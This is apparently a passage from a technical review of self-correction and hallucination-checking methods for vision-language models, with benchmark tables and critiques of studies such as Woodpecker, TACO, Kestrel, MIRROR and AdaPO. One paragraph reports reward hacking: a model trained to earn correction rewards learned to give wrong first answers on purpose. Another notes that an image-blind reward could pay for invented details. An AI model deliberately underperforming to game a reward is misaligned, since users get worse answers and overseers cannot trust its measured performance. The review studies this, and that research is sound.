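A request that implies a mistake can lead a model to spoil more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues found that prompts to check a statement led models to reject true statements as well as false ones. Such a prompt makes the model more likely to reject its earlier text, but no better at identifying the errors in it.

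### Changing the image in plain view

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models update their answers when the user openly sends a second image. In each of its 687 image pairs, a small edit changes the correct answer to the same question. In one condition, the model receives the two images in separate conversations. In the other, it answers the question about the first image and then receives the second in the same conversation, but the user doesn't ask it to re-examine anything.

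The table shows how often models answered both images correctly, and how often they gave the same answer to both (%). The second measure excludes some pairs. For separate conversations, it covers only pairs where the model got at least one image right:

| Model | Both right, separate | Both right, same conversation | Same answer, separate | Same answer, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 49.3 | 6.8 | 39.2 |
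| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 69.1 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 76.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 13.1 | 21.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 31.0 | 50.6 | 13.2 |

An earlier answer in the conversation made most of these models less accurate on a new image. Qwen3.6-Plus was among the best when each image had its own conversation, but it lost 31 points when both images came in the same one. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o improved, perhaps because it could compare the two images.

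The two repetition rates are not strictly comparable because they use different sets of pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right avoids this problem, but the single-conversation runs seem to have had a lower token limit (1,024 instead of 4,096), which could have cut off some answers. A changed answer also doesn't always show that the model looked again. In a separate control, GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40% of edits that should have made no difference.

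The prompt also told models not to write out their reasoning, so the visible conversation contained the first answer but no observations to reuse. Many models still repeated that answer. This complicates the finding in *Recompute or Reuse?* that the final answer has little influence. An answer may add little when the text already contains a full argument for it, but still influence the model when it appears alone.

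## Removing hallucinations by checking the answer against the image

When a model rereads its answer, that text can influence it more than the image does. One way to reduce this problem is to check the answer in small pieces, if possible with evidence the model didn't have the first time. Several methods do this without changing the model's weights, whereas systems such as MIRROR train a model to check the image.

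### From claims to a corrected answer

Most of these methods follow some version of four steps. Suppose a model writes "A man in a red hat is walking two dogs."

1. Split the answer into claims: there is a man, he is wearing a hat, the hat is red, there are two dogs, and he is walking them.
2. Pick out the doubtful claims, or keep them all.
3. Check each one against the image, usually by asking a short question.
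4. Rewrite the answer to fit the results.

The model can answer these short questions without seeing the rest of its description, so an early mistake has less influence on the checks. But the procedure checks only claims in the description, so if the description leaves out a child standing next to the man, no question will cover the child. A faulty check can also delete a true claim.

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu et al., 2023) brought this approach to VLMs. GPT-3.5, which had no access to the image, picked out the objects in an answer and wrote questions about them. An object detector, Grounding DINO, counted the objects, and a second VLM, BLIP-2, answered questions about their attributes. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the answer. On the random version of POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether objects are present, four VLMs scored between 54.7% and 86.0% before correction and between 85.3% and 87.7% after.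 The scores of such different models probably ended up this close because the detector determined most of the corrected answers.

*Volcano* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model that criticises its answer, revises it, and then decides which version to keep. The model has no outside help while answering, but Lee and colleagues trained it on examples of criticism and revision. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, 52% of its first answers contained a hallucination. Revision without the final decision raised this to 56%, while the full loop lowered it to 49%. Each change amounts to three or four questions.

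### Where the new information comes from

Later methods differ mainly in what they add during the check. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) uses a stronger VLM to find errors in the chain of thought. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) shows the model enlarged parts of the image. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan et al., 2026) introduces TACO, which uses several wordings of each question. *InEx* (Yang, Yuan et al., AAAI 2026) compares the answer with a caption and an edited image. *Kestrel* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) uses SAM3, a model that outlines every instance of a named object.

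| Method | Source of new information | What rewrites the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | Object detector and second VLM | GPT-3.5 |
| Volcano | Nothing, but its weights are trained | The model itself |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The model itself |
| Sanogo and Ardiccioni | Enlarged crops, chosen with the model's own confidence signals | Fixed rules |
| TACO | The model's answers to reworded questions | Claude, without the image |
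| InEx | Detailed caption, image editor and similarity score | The model itself |
| Kestrel | Outlines, boxes and crops from SAM3 | The model itself |

Only Volcano performs intrinsic self-correction, and it needed special training for it. TACO comes close because the model itself makes every judgement about the image, but another model writes the questions and the final text. A crop shows only what was in the original picture, but it gives the encoder more pixels for each object, so it can recover a detail that was lost in the first pass.

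The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sums up the evidence on revising outputs as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". Testing that rule on any of these methods requires knowing how well the same loop performs without its external signal.

### Correcting the reasoning step by step

Uppaal and colleagues check the chain of thought because a model can reach a right answer after describing the image wrongly. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then labels each sentence of the chain as perception (a claim about the image) or reasoning (an inference), and marks every perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful perception rate is

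UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

In one example, a model compared two drawings of a solution and wrote that one contained five particles and the other four. The annotator marked one of these two perception sentences as unfaithful.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled reasoning chains for 300 questions by hand. The judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on the number of perception sentences and 0.69 on the number of unfaithful ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. For science questions, agreement on the number of unfaithful sentences was only 0.56. These scores compare counts for each chain, so the judge could score well even if it flagged different sentences from the researchers.

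The correction works during generation. The model writes its chain, and a detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first unfaithful sentence. The model then learns that this sentence describes the image wrongly and rewrites it, up to three times, until the detector accepts it. From there the model writes the rest of the chain again, and the detector checks the new part. Uppaal and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

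| Model and test | UPR (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

The unfaithful rate fell by more than half in every case. Accuracy rose in five of the six, though Ocean-R1 gained only one correct answer out of 300, and OpenVLThinker lost nine. The MMVP accuracies are also strangely low, since three of the four models started well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options. The scoring may have marked many replies wrong because they named no readable option. If so, some of the gain could come from clearer replies.

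The fall in UPR probably also overstates the improvement, because the model in effect rewrites a sentence until one Claude model (the detector) accepts it, and then another Claude model (the judge) grades the result. The detector's labels almost perfectly matched the judge's (an F1 score of 97.8 for unfaithful steps), but the judge agreed with humans much less.

Of 5,532 flagged sentences, the detector accepted 2,096 after one rewrite, 794 after two and 425 after three, and rejected the other 2,217. Uppaal and colleagues describe over 90% as corrected within three attempts, but these counts work out to 60%. The success rate fell with each attempt, from 38% to 23% to 16% of the remaining sentences, so allowing more attempts would probably have helped little.

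Acceptance by the detector does not prove that a sentence is right. Let g be the chance that a rewrite is correct, d the share of wrong rewrites that the detector catches, and e the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of accepted rewrites that are still wrong is

(1 − g)(1 − d) / [(1 − g)(1 − d) + g(1 − e)]

If g is 30%, d is 90% and e is 10%, about 21% of the accepted rewrites are wrong. So even a good detector can let many errors through if the model rarely produces a correct description.

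### Enlarging what the model overlooked

Sanogo and Ardiccioni use the model's own uncertainty to decide where to look. Their score is

u = 0.30 × entropy + 0.25 × dispersion + 0.25 × inconsistency + 0.20 × hedging

Entropy measures how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens, and dispersion measures how widely it spread its attention over the image. Inconsistency is how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and hedging is the share of words such as "possibly". If the score u is above 0.3, the software finds regions that received little attention, enlarges them by 1.5 and 2 times, and asks the model a specific question about each crop. Rules then remove a contradicted claim, add a detail, or make the wording more cautious. However, more cautious wording adds hedging, which raises the score that the loop is meant to lower.

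Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the only model tested. Its accuracy on the 3,000 adversarial POPE questions rose from 75.9% to 78.7% after one round of checking, 79.8% after two and 80.6% after three, so 60% of the gain came in the first round. In one case, the model gave an 85% probability that there was a fork on a table that had none. With an enlarged crop of the table, the probability fell to 42% and then to 12%.

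Removing parts of the method shows what contributed:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 75.9 |
| Random choice of what to re-examine | 77.2 |
| Original resolution only | 78.1 |
| No inconsistency score | 79.4 |
| Full method | 80.6 |

In the second row, blind self-correction beat the single pass by 1.3 points, although Sanogo and Ardiccioni conclude from that row that the method is ineffective. The enlarged crops account for just over half of the total gain.

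The loop's low starting score is a larger concern. Liu and colleagues report 85.2% for a single pass by the same model on the same kind of adversarial questions, while the loop reached only 80.6% after three rounds. The prompts or image settings probably differed, and a better setup might have removed many of the errors without any loop.

On MMHal-Bench, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a drop of about nine responses out of 96. No whole number of responses gives 28.7%, so that figure may be an average over several runs. The gains were largest for attributes and counts, at about 12 points, and smaller for relations, at 5.4 points. Cropping the image does little when the person is already clear but the model mistakes walking for running.

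Zooming in doesn't always help newer models either. When Mao and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B as an agent with a zoom tool, its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 91.0% on random POPE questions about COCO photographs, but fell from 81.9% to 78.0% on adversarial questions from A-OKVQA, another image dataset. Accuracy may have fallen because cropping removes context that the model needs to recognise an object.

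### Rewordings, captions and outlines

TACO rests on the idea that a model with a firm grasp of the image should give the same answer however the question is worded. Claude splits the answer into yes-or-no questions about single facts and rewords each one. The VLM answers all the versions, and its confidence in the majority answer ā is the share of the n answers that agree with it:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = ā]

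A second version weights each answer by the probability the VLM assigned to it. All the questions are phrased positively, because the tested models often misread negative ones such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?"

This is a majority vote over wordings and, like other majority votes, it preserves an error that all of them share. But answers varied more across wordings when the majority was wrong, so disagreement helped indicate errors. The weighted version raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 79.6% to 84.9% on adversarial POPE questions. It raised CogVLM2's score from 84.8% to 85.6% on the same questions, but lowered it from 88.5% to 87.4% on random ones.

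It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the rewordings. POPE questions already ask about a single fact, so TACO without the rewordings should do little more than ask the original question. Yet this version raised LLaVA's accuracy on random questions from 83.5% to 89.0%, and the rewordings added only another 0.3 points. Most of that gain may come from a difference in how the researchers sampled or scored the answers. The rewordings mattered more on adversarial questions, where they added 3.2 points.

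InEx changes more of the process. While the model writes, software monitors how its attention is spread over the text and image, and strengthens the visual information when the pattern suggests a hallucination. A text agent then compares the answer with a detailed caption. If they conflict, the model revises its answer, an image editor changes the picture to match the new answer, and a visual agent compares the edited picture with the original. If the model reports a dolphin where the image shows a seagull, the editor has to change the picture, so it should no longer match the original. If the answer is true, the edit should change little. This check is better suited to catching invented objects than omitted ones, because an incomplete description gives the editor nothing to correct.

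Kestrel gets its evidence from SAM3. If the question is how many dogs there are, SAM3 outlines each dog and the software records the number of outlines. The VLM then judges whether this evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. It changes its answer only when its confidence passes a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Across nine POPE tests, Kestrel raised average accuracy by 3.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.0 for InternVL3.5-8B, with the largest gains on harder questions.

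The size of a gain is a poor guide to which method is best, because the base models differ so much. InEx, which uses several agents, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 88.1% on POPE questions about COCO photographs, averaged over the three kinds of question. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored nearly as high on such questions, 87.4%, in a single pass.

Outside evidence can also make a strong model worse. When Mao and colleagues applied Woodpecker to InternVL3.5-8B, the model's score on the hallucination part of MME fell from 743 to 715 out of 800. It lost points on counting, position and colour. Woodpecker's tools had helped the weak models of 2023, but they were probably no more reliable than InternVL3.5-8B itself.

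### What a review achieves without the new evidence

The Kestrel study has the clearest control. Mao and colleagues added the parts of their system to Qwen3-VL-8B one at a time, using 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 87.37 |
| Plain self-refinement | 87.44 |
| SAM3 evidence, without verification or revision | 87.50 |
| Verification and revision, without SAM3 | 87.58 |
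| Full system, without evidence written as text | 88.61 |
| Full system | 89.45 |

Plain self-refinement gained about six questions, compared with 187 for the full system. It did no harm, unlike the reviews that He and colleagues tested on older models. Splitting the answer into claims and verifying them added almost nothing on its own, as did supplying evidence from SAM3, but combining them helped. Writing the evidence out as text added another 0.8 points. This fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues that models correct themselves more readily when given the true fact in words. However, the comparison doesn't include SAM3 answering the questions alone, so it doesn't show how much the VLM's judgement contributes.

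Uppaal and colleagues tested something similar by changing the detector. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP:

| Detector | UPR (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |

The loop becomes intrinsic self-correction when ThinkLite-VL acts as its own detector. In that setup, it removed less than a quarter of the unfaithful steps and lost five right answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the reasoning became almost as faithful as with Claude, but accuracy fell by three points, so more faithful reasoning does not reliably produce better answers. Part of the gain with Claude may come from the information in its verdicts. For example, a model that learns it wrongly described a door as open can infer that the door is closed.

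Neither TACO nor InEx was tested with a control of this kind. Liu and colleagues compare TACO with a direct answer and with a decoding method that contrasts the image with a distorted copy. Yang and colleagues test InEx with parts removed, but its text agent always has the caption to compare with. A simpler review might therefore have brought some of the benefit of both methods.

### Real objects that disappear

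On the random POPE questions, Woodpecker removed 13 of LLaVA's 18 false "yes" answers, but it also reduced the correct "yes" answers from 126 to 118, out of 150 questions about objects that were present.

The loop of Sanogo and Ardiccioni had a similar drawback, which their accuracy figures do not show. The share of "yes" answers on adversarial questions fell from 68.2% to 56.4%. Half of the objects that POPE asks about are present in the images, so this drop and the accuracy figures imply that after correction the model claimed to see 26% of the absent objects, down from 42%, but missed 13% of the real ones, up from 6%. The last four percentages are estimates, and they do not exactly fit the published F1 scores.

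For TACO, the benchmark AMBER measures both sides in free descriptions, with CHAIR for invented objects and coverage for the percentage of real objects that the description includes:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | CHAIR (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5 → 29.1 | 11.7 → 6.5 | 51.1 → 48.5 |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9 → 36.6 | 11.3 → 7.6 | 61.9 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8 → 28.4 | 6.7 → 5.3 | 63.3 → 61.9 |

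Coverage fell by only two or three points, which Liu and colleagues call a minimal loss of information, but real objects far outnumber invented ones, so even this small loss can mean that about as many real objects are removed as invented ones. If coverage tracks the number of real objects mentioned, TACO removed about six invented objects and four or five real ones for every 100 objects in LLaVA's original descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it removed fewer than two invented objects and about two real ones. The trade-off becomes less favourable as a model's original descriptions improve.

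InEx is the exception, lowering the CHAIR score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 15.4% to 13.3% while raising coverage of real objects from 77.1% to 83.2%. By the same rough calculation, the added real objects account for about half of the fall in the CHAIR score, and the number of invented objects fell by only about a tenth. The detailed caption may have supplied objects that the first answer left out.

Mao and colleagues report that most of Kestrel's corrections fixed errors and few made right answers wrong. For POPE, they report only accuracy, which does not distinguish invented objects from missed ones.

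### What a correction costs

All of these methods need far more computation than a single pass. For a description with m claims and n wordings of each, TACO takes mn + m + 3 calls, including the first answer. The table uses ten claims and ten wordings:

| Method | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|
| Volcano | Up to 10 calls |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Up to 18 calls for a chain with two unfaithful sentences, half of them to Claude |
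| Sanogo and Ardiccioni | 8 calls for two rounds |
| TACO | 113 calls |
| Kestrel | 18.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 for a single pass |

Sanogo and Ardiccioni put the overhead at five times a single pass in one place and eight times in another, while their measured times are 8 seconds and 3 seconds. Yang and colleagues don't report the total overhead for InEx, but each of its text checks can combine three outputs from each of four perspectives, and every further round also requires an edited image.

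With this much computation, a model could also answer the question several times and take a majority vote, but none of the five later studies compares its method with a vote that uses the same amount of computation. Changing how the model selects its words can take even less. OPERA, a method of this kind, scored 87.50% with Qwen3-VL-8B on adversarial questions about COCO photographs, and Kestrel scored 87.53%. On the A-OKVQA images, Kestrel scored 2.9 points higher than OPERA.

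Running fewer rounds would save some time. Kestrel's first round produced 92% of its gain on the COCO photographs, and the third slightly lowered accuracy. Even one round took 12 seconds, about 15 times as long as answering once.

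## Training models to reflect on the image

Checks with outside tools make every answer slower and more expensive. Training is a large expense only once, and it may improve the model's first answer, its review, or both. A trained model that scores higher after a review may not have learned to review, because its first answer may have improved just as much, so it is important to compare its first and revised answers. Apart from one version of VL-Rethinker, the trained models below are open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters.

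### Learning from fixed and broken answers

He and colleagues, whose review messages mostly lowered accuracy, also used those reviews as training material:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then reviews its answer after the message about missed details.
2. The answer key sorts the results into kept, fixed, broken and still wrong.
3. Each fixed or broken answer becomes a pair of responses, one right and one wrong. The other results are discarded.
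4. The model trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer the right response.

With R⁺ for the right response and R⁻ for the wrong one, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(R⁺)/π₀(R⁺)) − log(π(R⁻)/π₀(R⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls when the right response gains probability relative to the wrong one. Both models receive only the image and the question, without a first answer or review message, so the model in training learns to give the better response immediately.

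The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over eight tests with equal weight. In the middle column, the models only imitated the right responses and never saw the wrong ones:

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.5-7B | 50.8 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-V1.5-13B | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| InternLM | 64.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| MiniCPM | 63.1 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The gains are small, between 1.2 and 1.9 points, and imitation alone produced at least half of each. Familiarity with the tests probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because all four models also improved on the three tests whose questions weren't used in training.

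The trained models answered in a single pass, so the whole gain is in the first answer. It is less clear that the reviews were necessary, since sampling the same question twice can also produce a right and a wrong response. The closest comparison is SIMA, an earlier method in which the model writes two separate answers and judges which is better. SIMA left LLaVA-V1.5-7B at 50.7%, but that could be because it relied on the model's own judgement, whereas He and colleagues used the answer key.

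### Learning to revise

Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Sherlock*, trained the revision itself. They started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used 20,000 annotated examples in three stages.

In the first stage, a briefly trained copy of the model writes responses to questions that already have good annotated ones. The model then learns to produce the annotated response Y⁺ in two situations, directly and after reading the weaker response Y⁻ with an instruction t to correct it. With x for the image and question, the loss is

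L = −log π(Y⁺ | x) − log π(Y⁺ | x, Y⁻, t)

The second stage trains the model on preferences. Software cuts off a good response at a random step, adds noise to the image and has the model write a new ending, which is usually worse. The model learns to replace the bad ending with the original, and to avoid spoiling a response that is already good.

The third stage needs no annotations. The model answers 5,000 new questions and revises each answer three times. If all three revisions give the same answer, the last becomes the preferred response, and a version of the first response with a noisy ending becomes the rejected one. Ding and Zhang ran this stage twice. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks:

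| Training | First answer | After three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20,000 examples, no training in correction | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| First-stage training on all 20,000 examples | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| After the second stage | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| After the third stage | 64.1 | 65.4 |

The final model's first answers scored 2.1 points higher than the model in the first row, and its reviews added another 1.3 points. More than half of the improvement therefore requires no review, though some of it may come from the extra questions in the third stage. These net scores do not show how many right answers the reviews changed to wrong ones.

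*Sherlock* also compares review with majority voting. A vote over eight answers scored 65.1, only 0.3 points below three rounds of review, but took twice as long. On HallusionBench, review raised the score from 48.7 to 51.2, while voting reached 49.3. A vote over four answers would have been a closer match in compute, since three rounds of review also produce four responses in total.

### Rewards for keeping and repairing answers

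Reinforcement learning can reward the outcome of a review directly, but the size of each reward matters. If repairing a wrong answer earns two points and keeping a right one earns one, the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose and then correcting itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose first-answer accuracy collapsed during training (*A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, AAAI 2026). When they rewarded keeping a right answer more than repairing a wrong one, the model barely improved between its first and second answers.

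Their method, AdaPO, changes the rewards according to how hard each question is for the model. The model answers a question several times, and each time it receives a message that there might be an error and answers again. If P is the share of first answers that are wrong, the rewards in one of their examples follow these formulas:

| Outcome | Reward | P = 50% | P = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept right | 1 − (P − 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.80 |
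| Repaired | 1 + (P − 0.6) | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Broken | −1 + 0.5P | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Still wrong | −1 − 0.5P | −1.25 | −1.40 |

AdaPO rewards correcting a wrong first answer more than keeping a right one only when over 60% of the first answers are wrong. It penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one less than answering wrongly both times, so that the risk of losing a right answer does not discourage the model from giving one. AdaPO also limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. It tightens this limit on the first answer when correcting is rewarded more, to discourage deliberate mistakes, and on the second answer when keeping is rewarded more, to discourage simple repetition.

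Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data. SCoRe is an earlier two-stage method for teaching self-correction. Average accuracy (%) on eight benchmarks was:

| Training | First answer | After review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 |
| Imitation | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| SCoRe | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 |

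Most of AdaPO's advantage over standard reinforcement learning came from its review, which added 2.6 points. Its first answers were only 0.6 points better. SCoRe gained almost as much from review, but ended below the untrained model's single-pass accuracy because its first answers had become worse. When Wang and colleagues removed AdaPO's changing rewards, review lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 53.8%.

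These results are among the best evidence that a VLM can learn intrinsic self-correction. However, the training used the same review message as the test, so the skill may not carry over to other wordings. AdaPO's second answer also doubles the number of responses, and the comparison does not include a majority vote.

### Reflection in words and reflection with a marked image

VL-Rethinker was trained to reflect only in text. Its reinforcement learning replays selected training examples and forces the model to rethink, which lengthens its chain of thought. Later studies of competing methods found little benefit for perception. The 7B version scored 84.2% on POPE, compared with 86.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. Ding and Zhang planted an error in the first half of VL-Rethinker's reasoning on 1,000 MathVista questions. The model then used a word such as "wait" or "check" in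 only 94 cases, and reached the right answer in 64% of those.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, argue that revision in text alone cannot reliably correct a misread image. Their system, MIRROR, gives the model a new image during the review. Suppose the model misreads a road sign:

1. It answers that the speed limit is 50.
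2. It writes that the number on the sign needs checking, and names the sign as the region to mark.
3. A separate model, Molmo-7B, finds the sign and puts a red dot on it.
4. The first model receives the marked image and answers again, or stops if it has no further doubts.

The training examples came from a VLM that had access to the right answers and played both a student who made mistakes and a teacher who corrected them. A language model then rewrote the teacher's remarks as the student's own doubts, so that "Your answer is incorrect" became a realisation that the previous answer was wrong. The resulting dataset has about 24,000 examples.

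The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, and for MIRROR with and without the review loop:

| Test | Before training | MIRROR, single pass | MIRROR, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.5 | 88.0 | 94.4 |
| HallusionBench | 68.7 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| MM-Vet (general questions) | 56.6 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 67.5 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

The abstract reports that MIRROR "improves performance and reduces visual hallucinations by an average of about 7.2%". This figure matches the average gain, in points, over all 12 tests, only two of which measure hallucination. MIRROR gained 8.0 points on POPE and 13.4 on HallusionBench, the two hallucination tests. The review produced most of the overall gain and all of the gain on HallusionBench.

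However, the review relies on information from Molmo-7B, so it is not intrinsic. A red dot on a dog, for example, nearly answers the question of whether there is a dog in the image. The tools alone were not enough on MM-Vet, where access to them without training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 1.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues report that control only for MM-Vet, and the outside help could matter more on POPE.

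On MM-Vet, MIRROR reviewed its answers to 19.8% of the questions. Of the reviewed answers, 69.0% changed from wrong to right and 3.5% from right to wrong. Review therefore fixed 96.5% of the initially wrong answers it covered and broke 12.3% of the initially right ones, a far better ratio than in any of the untrained reviews described earlier.

These counts imply a net gain of about 13 points over all questions, but the final score was only 6.8 points above MIRROR's single-pass score. The first answers in the review loop must therefore have been worse than the single-pass answers, and perhaps worse than those of the untrained model. This calculation is rough because MM-Vet gives partial credit. The first answers may be worse because the model learns to imitate the whole dialogue in its training examples, including the student's mistakes. Part of the review's gain may then come from repairing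 errors that the training introduced.

### Rewards for noticing something new

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to look again without tools or a new image. Their method, Visual Re-Examination (VRE), adds a reflection between the model's reasoning and its final answer. The model first answers each training question eight times, and the results determine what kind of reflection it practises:

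| Result of the eight attempts | Reflection |
|---|---|
| All right | Adds supporting details from the image |
| Mixed, and this attempt was wrong | Finds and corrects the mistake |
| Mixed, and this attempt was right | Rechecks the important details |
| All wrong | None, as the question is set aside |

The same model writes these reflections, and training keeps only those that end in a correct answer. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer and 0.4 for a reflection that adds new visual information, minus penalties for bad formatting. A final round of imitation learning uses hard questions the model has since learned to solve.

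The language model that awards the 0.4 points has no access to the image. It can detect when a reflection reports a new detail, but not whether that detail is in the image, so an invented detail could earn the reward. The reward for a correct answer limits this problem, because a false detail that makes the answer wrong loses more reward than it gains. However, an invented detail that does not affect the answer is not penalised.

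Lv and colleagues report gains at every stage of training. On V*-Bench, which contains questions about small details in large images, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.1% after the first stage, 83.8% after reinforcement learning and 84.3% at the end. Accuracy on MathVista rose from 68.2% to 71.2%. Answers also became more consistently correct. On the questions used for reinforcement learning, the share for which every sampled answer was correct rose from 30.8% after the first stage to 58.1% at the end.

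None of this shows whether the reflection itself helped, because the study does not include a model trained on the same data without the reflection or compare answers before and after the reflection. Lv and colleagues say that VRE substantially reduces hallucinations, but the study does not include a dedicated hallucination test.

Their other evidence is indirect. Attention to the image rose during reflections, but in the image-swap tests more attention did not guarantee that a model used the visual information. Lv and colleagues also found that VRE's reflections were harder to predict from the preceding text than those of a similar method. They took this as a sign of new visual evidence, but an invented detail would also be hard to predict.

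In one of their examples, the model reached the right answer despite a failed reflection. Asked to find the diameter of a circle, it first chose 5√2. In its reflection, it correctly identified a right angle but missed that its radius of 5 was impossible. It then calculated a diameter of 10, declared that the actual length was 10√2, and chose the right option. After the final stage of training, the model noticed the contradiction and calculated the diameter correctly. However, the error it corrected was in its geometry, not in its reading of the image.

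### Seeing where an answer points

*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) most clearly separates first answers from reviews. In one of its tasks, the model gives the coordinates of an item in a table or chart. Software puts a red dot at that position and returns a small crop centred on the dot. The model can then move the dot or accept its answer. In the other task, the model plans a route through a maze and sees the route drawn on the map. In both tasks, the new image shows the model its answer in place but does not indicate whether the answer is right.

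Their training method, VRRL, has three parts that teach the model to recover from mistakes:

- Random turn masking updates the model only on the turns after a randomly chosen point. Earlier turns still form part of the input, but the model is not trained to repeat the mistakes in them.
- Buffered roll-in starts some attempts from saved failures, so that the model still has errors to practise on as it improves.
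- A reflection reward gives partial credit when a revised answer is closer to the target, even if it is still wrong.

Tang and colleagues trained models on small mazes and tested them on larger ones. The table shows accuracy (%) on the larger mazes. The first-route figures for VRRL come from subtracting the reported gain from reflection:

| Model and training | First route | Final route |
|---|---|---|
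| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, standard reinforcement learning | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VRRL | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, standard reinforcement learning | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VRRL | 29.2 | 52.2 |

VRRL's first routes were slightly worse than those from standard training, so its whole advantage came from revision. On small mazes like those in training, VRRL ended 2.0 and 4.1 points behind standard training. Revision seems to help most when the task is unfamiliar and the first answer is often wrong.

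The pointing task gave a different result. On unfamiliar tables and charts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 30.1% with standard single-answer training and 45.7% with VRRL. When Tang and colleagues added only buffered roll-in to multi-turn training, the model stopped revising its first answers entirely but still scored 42.6%. Practice at repairing mistakes can therefore improve the first answer even if the model no longer reflects.

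Without special training, models made little use of the red dot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often repeated its previous coordinates, including in 77% of its attempts to find a value inside a table. VL-Rethinker-7B, which had not been trained on this task, averaged 4.6% on the unfamiliar pointing tests, below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 8.8%. VRRL has no direct equivalent for most questions about photographs, because software cannot draw the answer on the image. Tang and colleagues did not test whether VRRL reduces hallucination.

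### Agreement between long and short answers

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, used a model's contradictions as the training signal. A model may mention a potted plant in a long description, then answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. Han and colleagues assume the short answer is more reliable. Their method has the model write several descriptions, turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and puts the questions to the same model. It then ranks the descriptions by how many claims the short answers contradict, and uses DPO to make the model prefer those with fewer contradictions.

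To test the assumption, they checked 100 short answers from each of two models by hand. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the percentages of short answers that were right were:

| Type of claim | "No" answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Object exists | 94 | 97 |
| Attribute | 80 | 82 |
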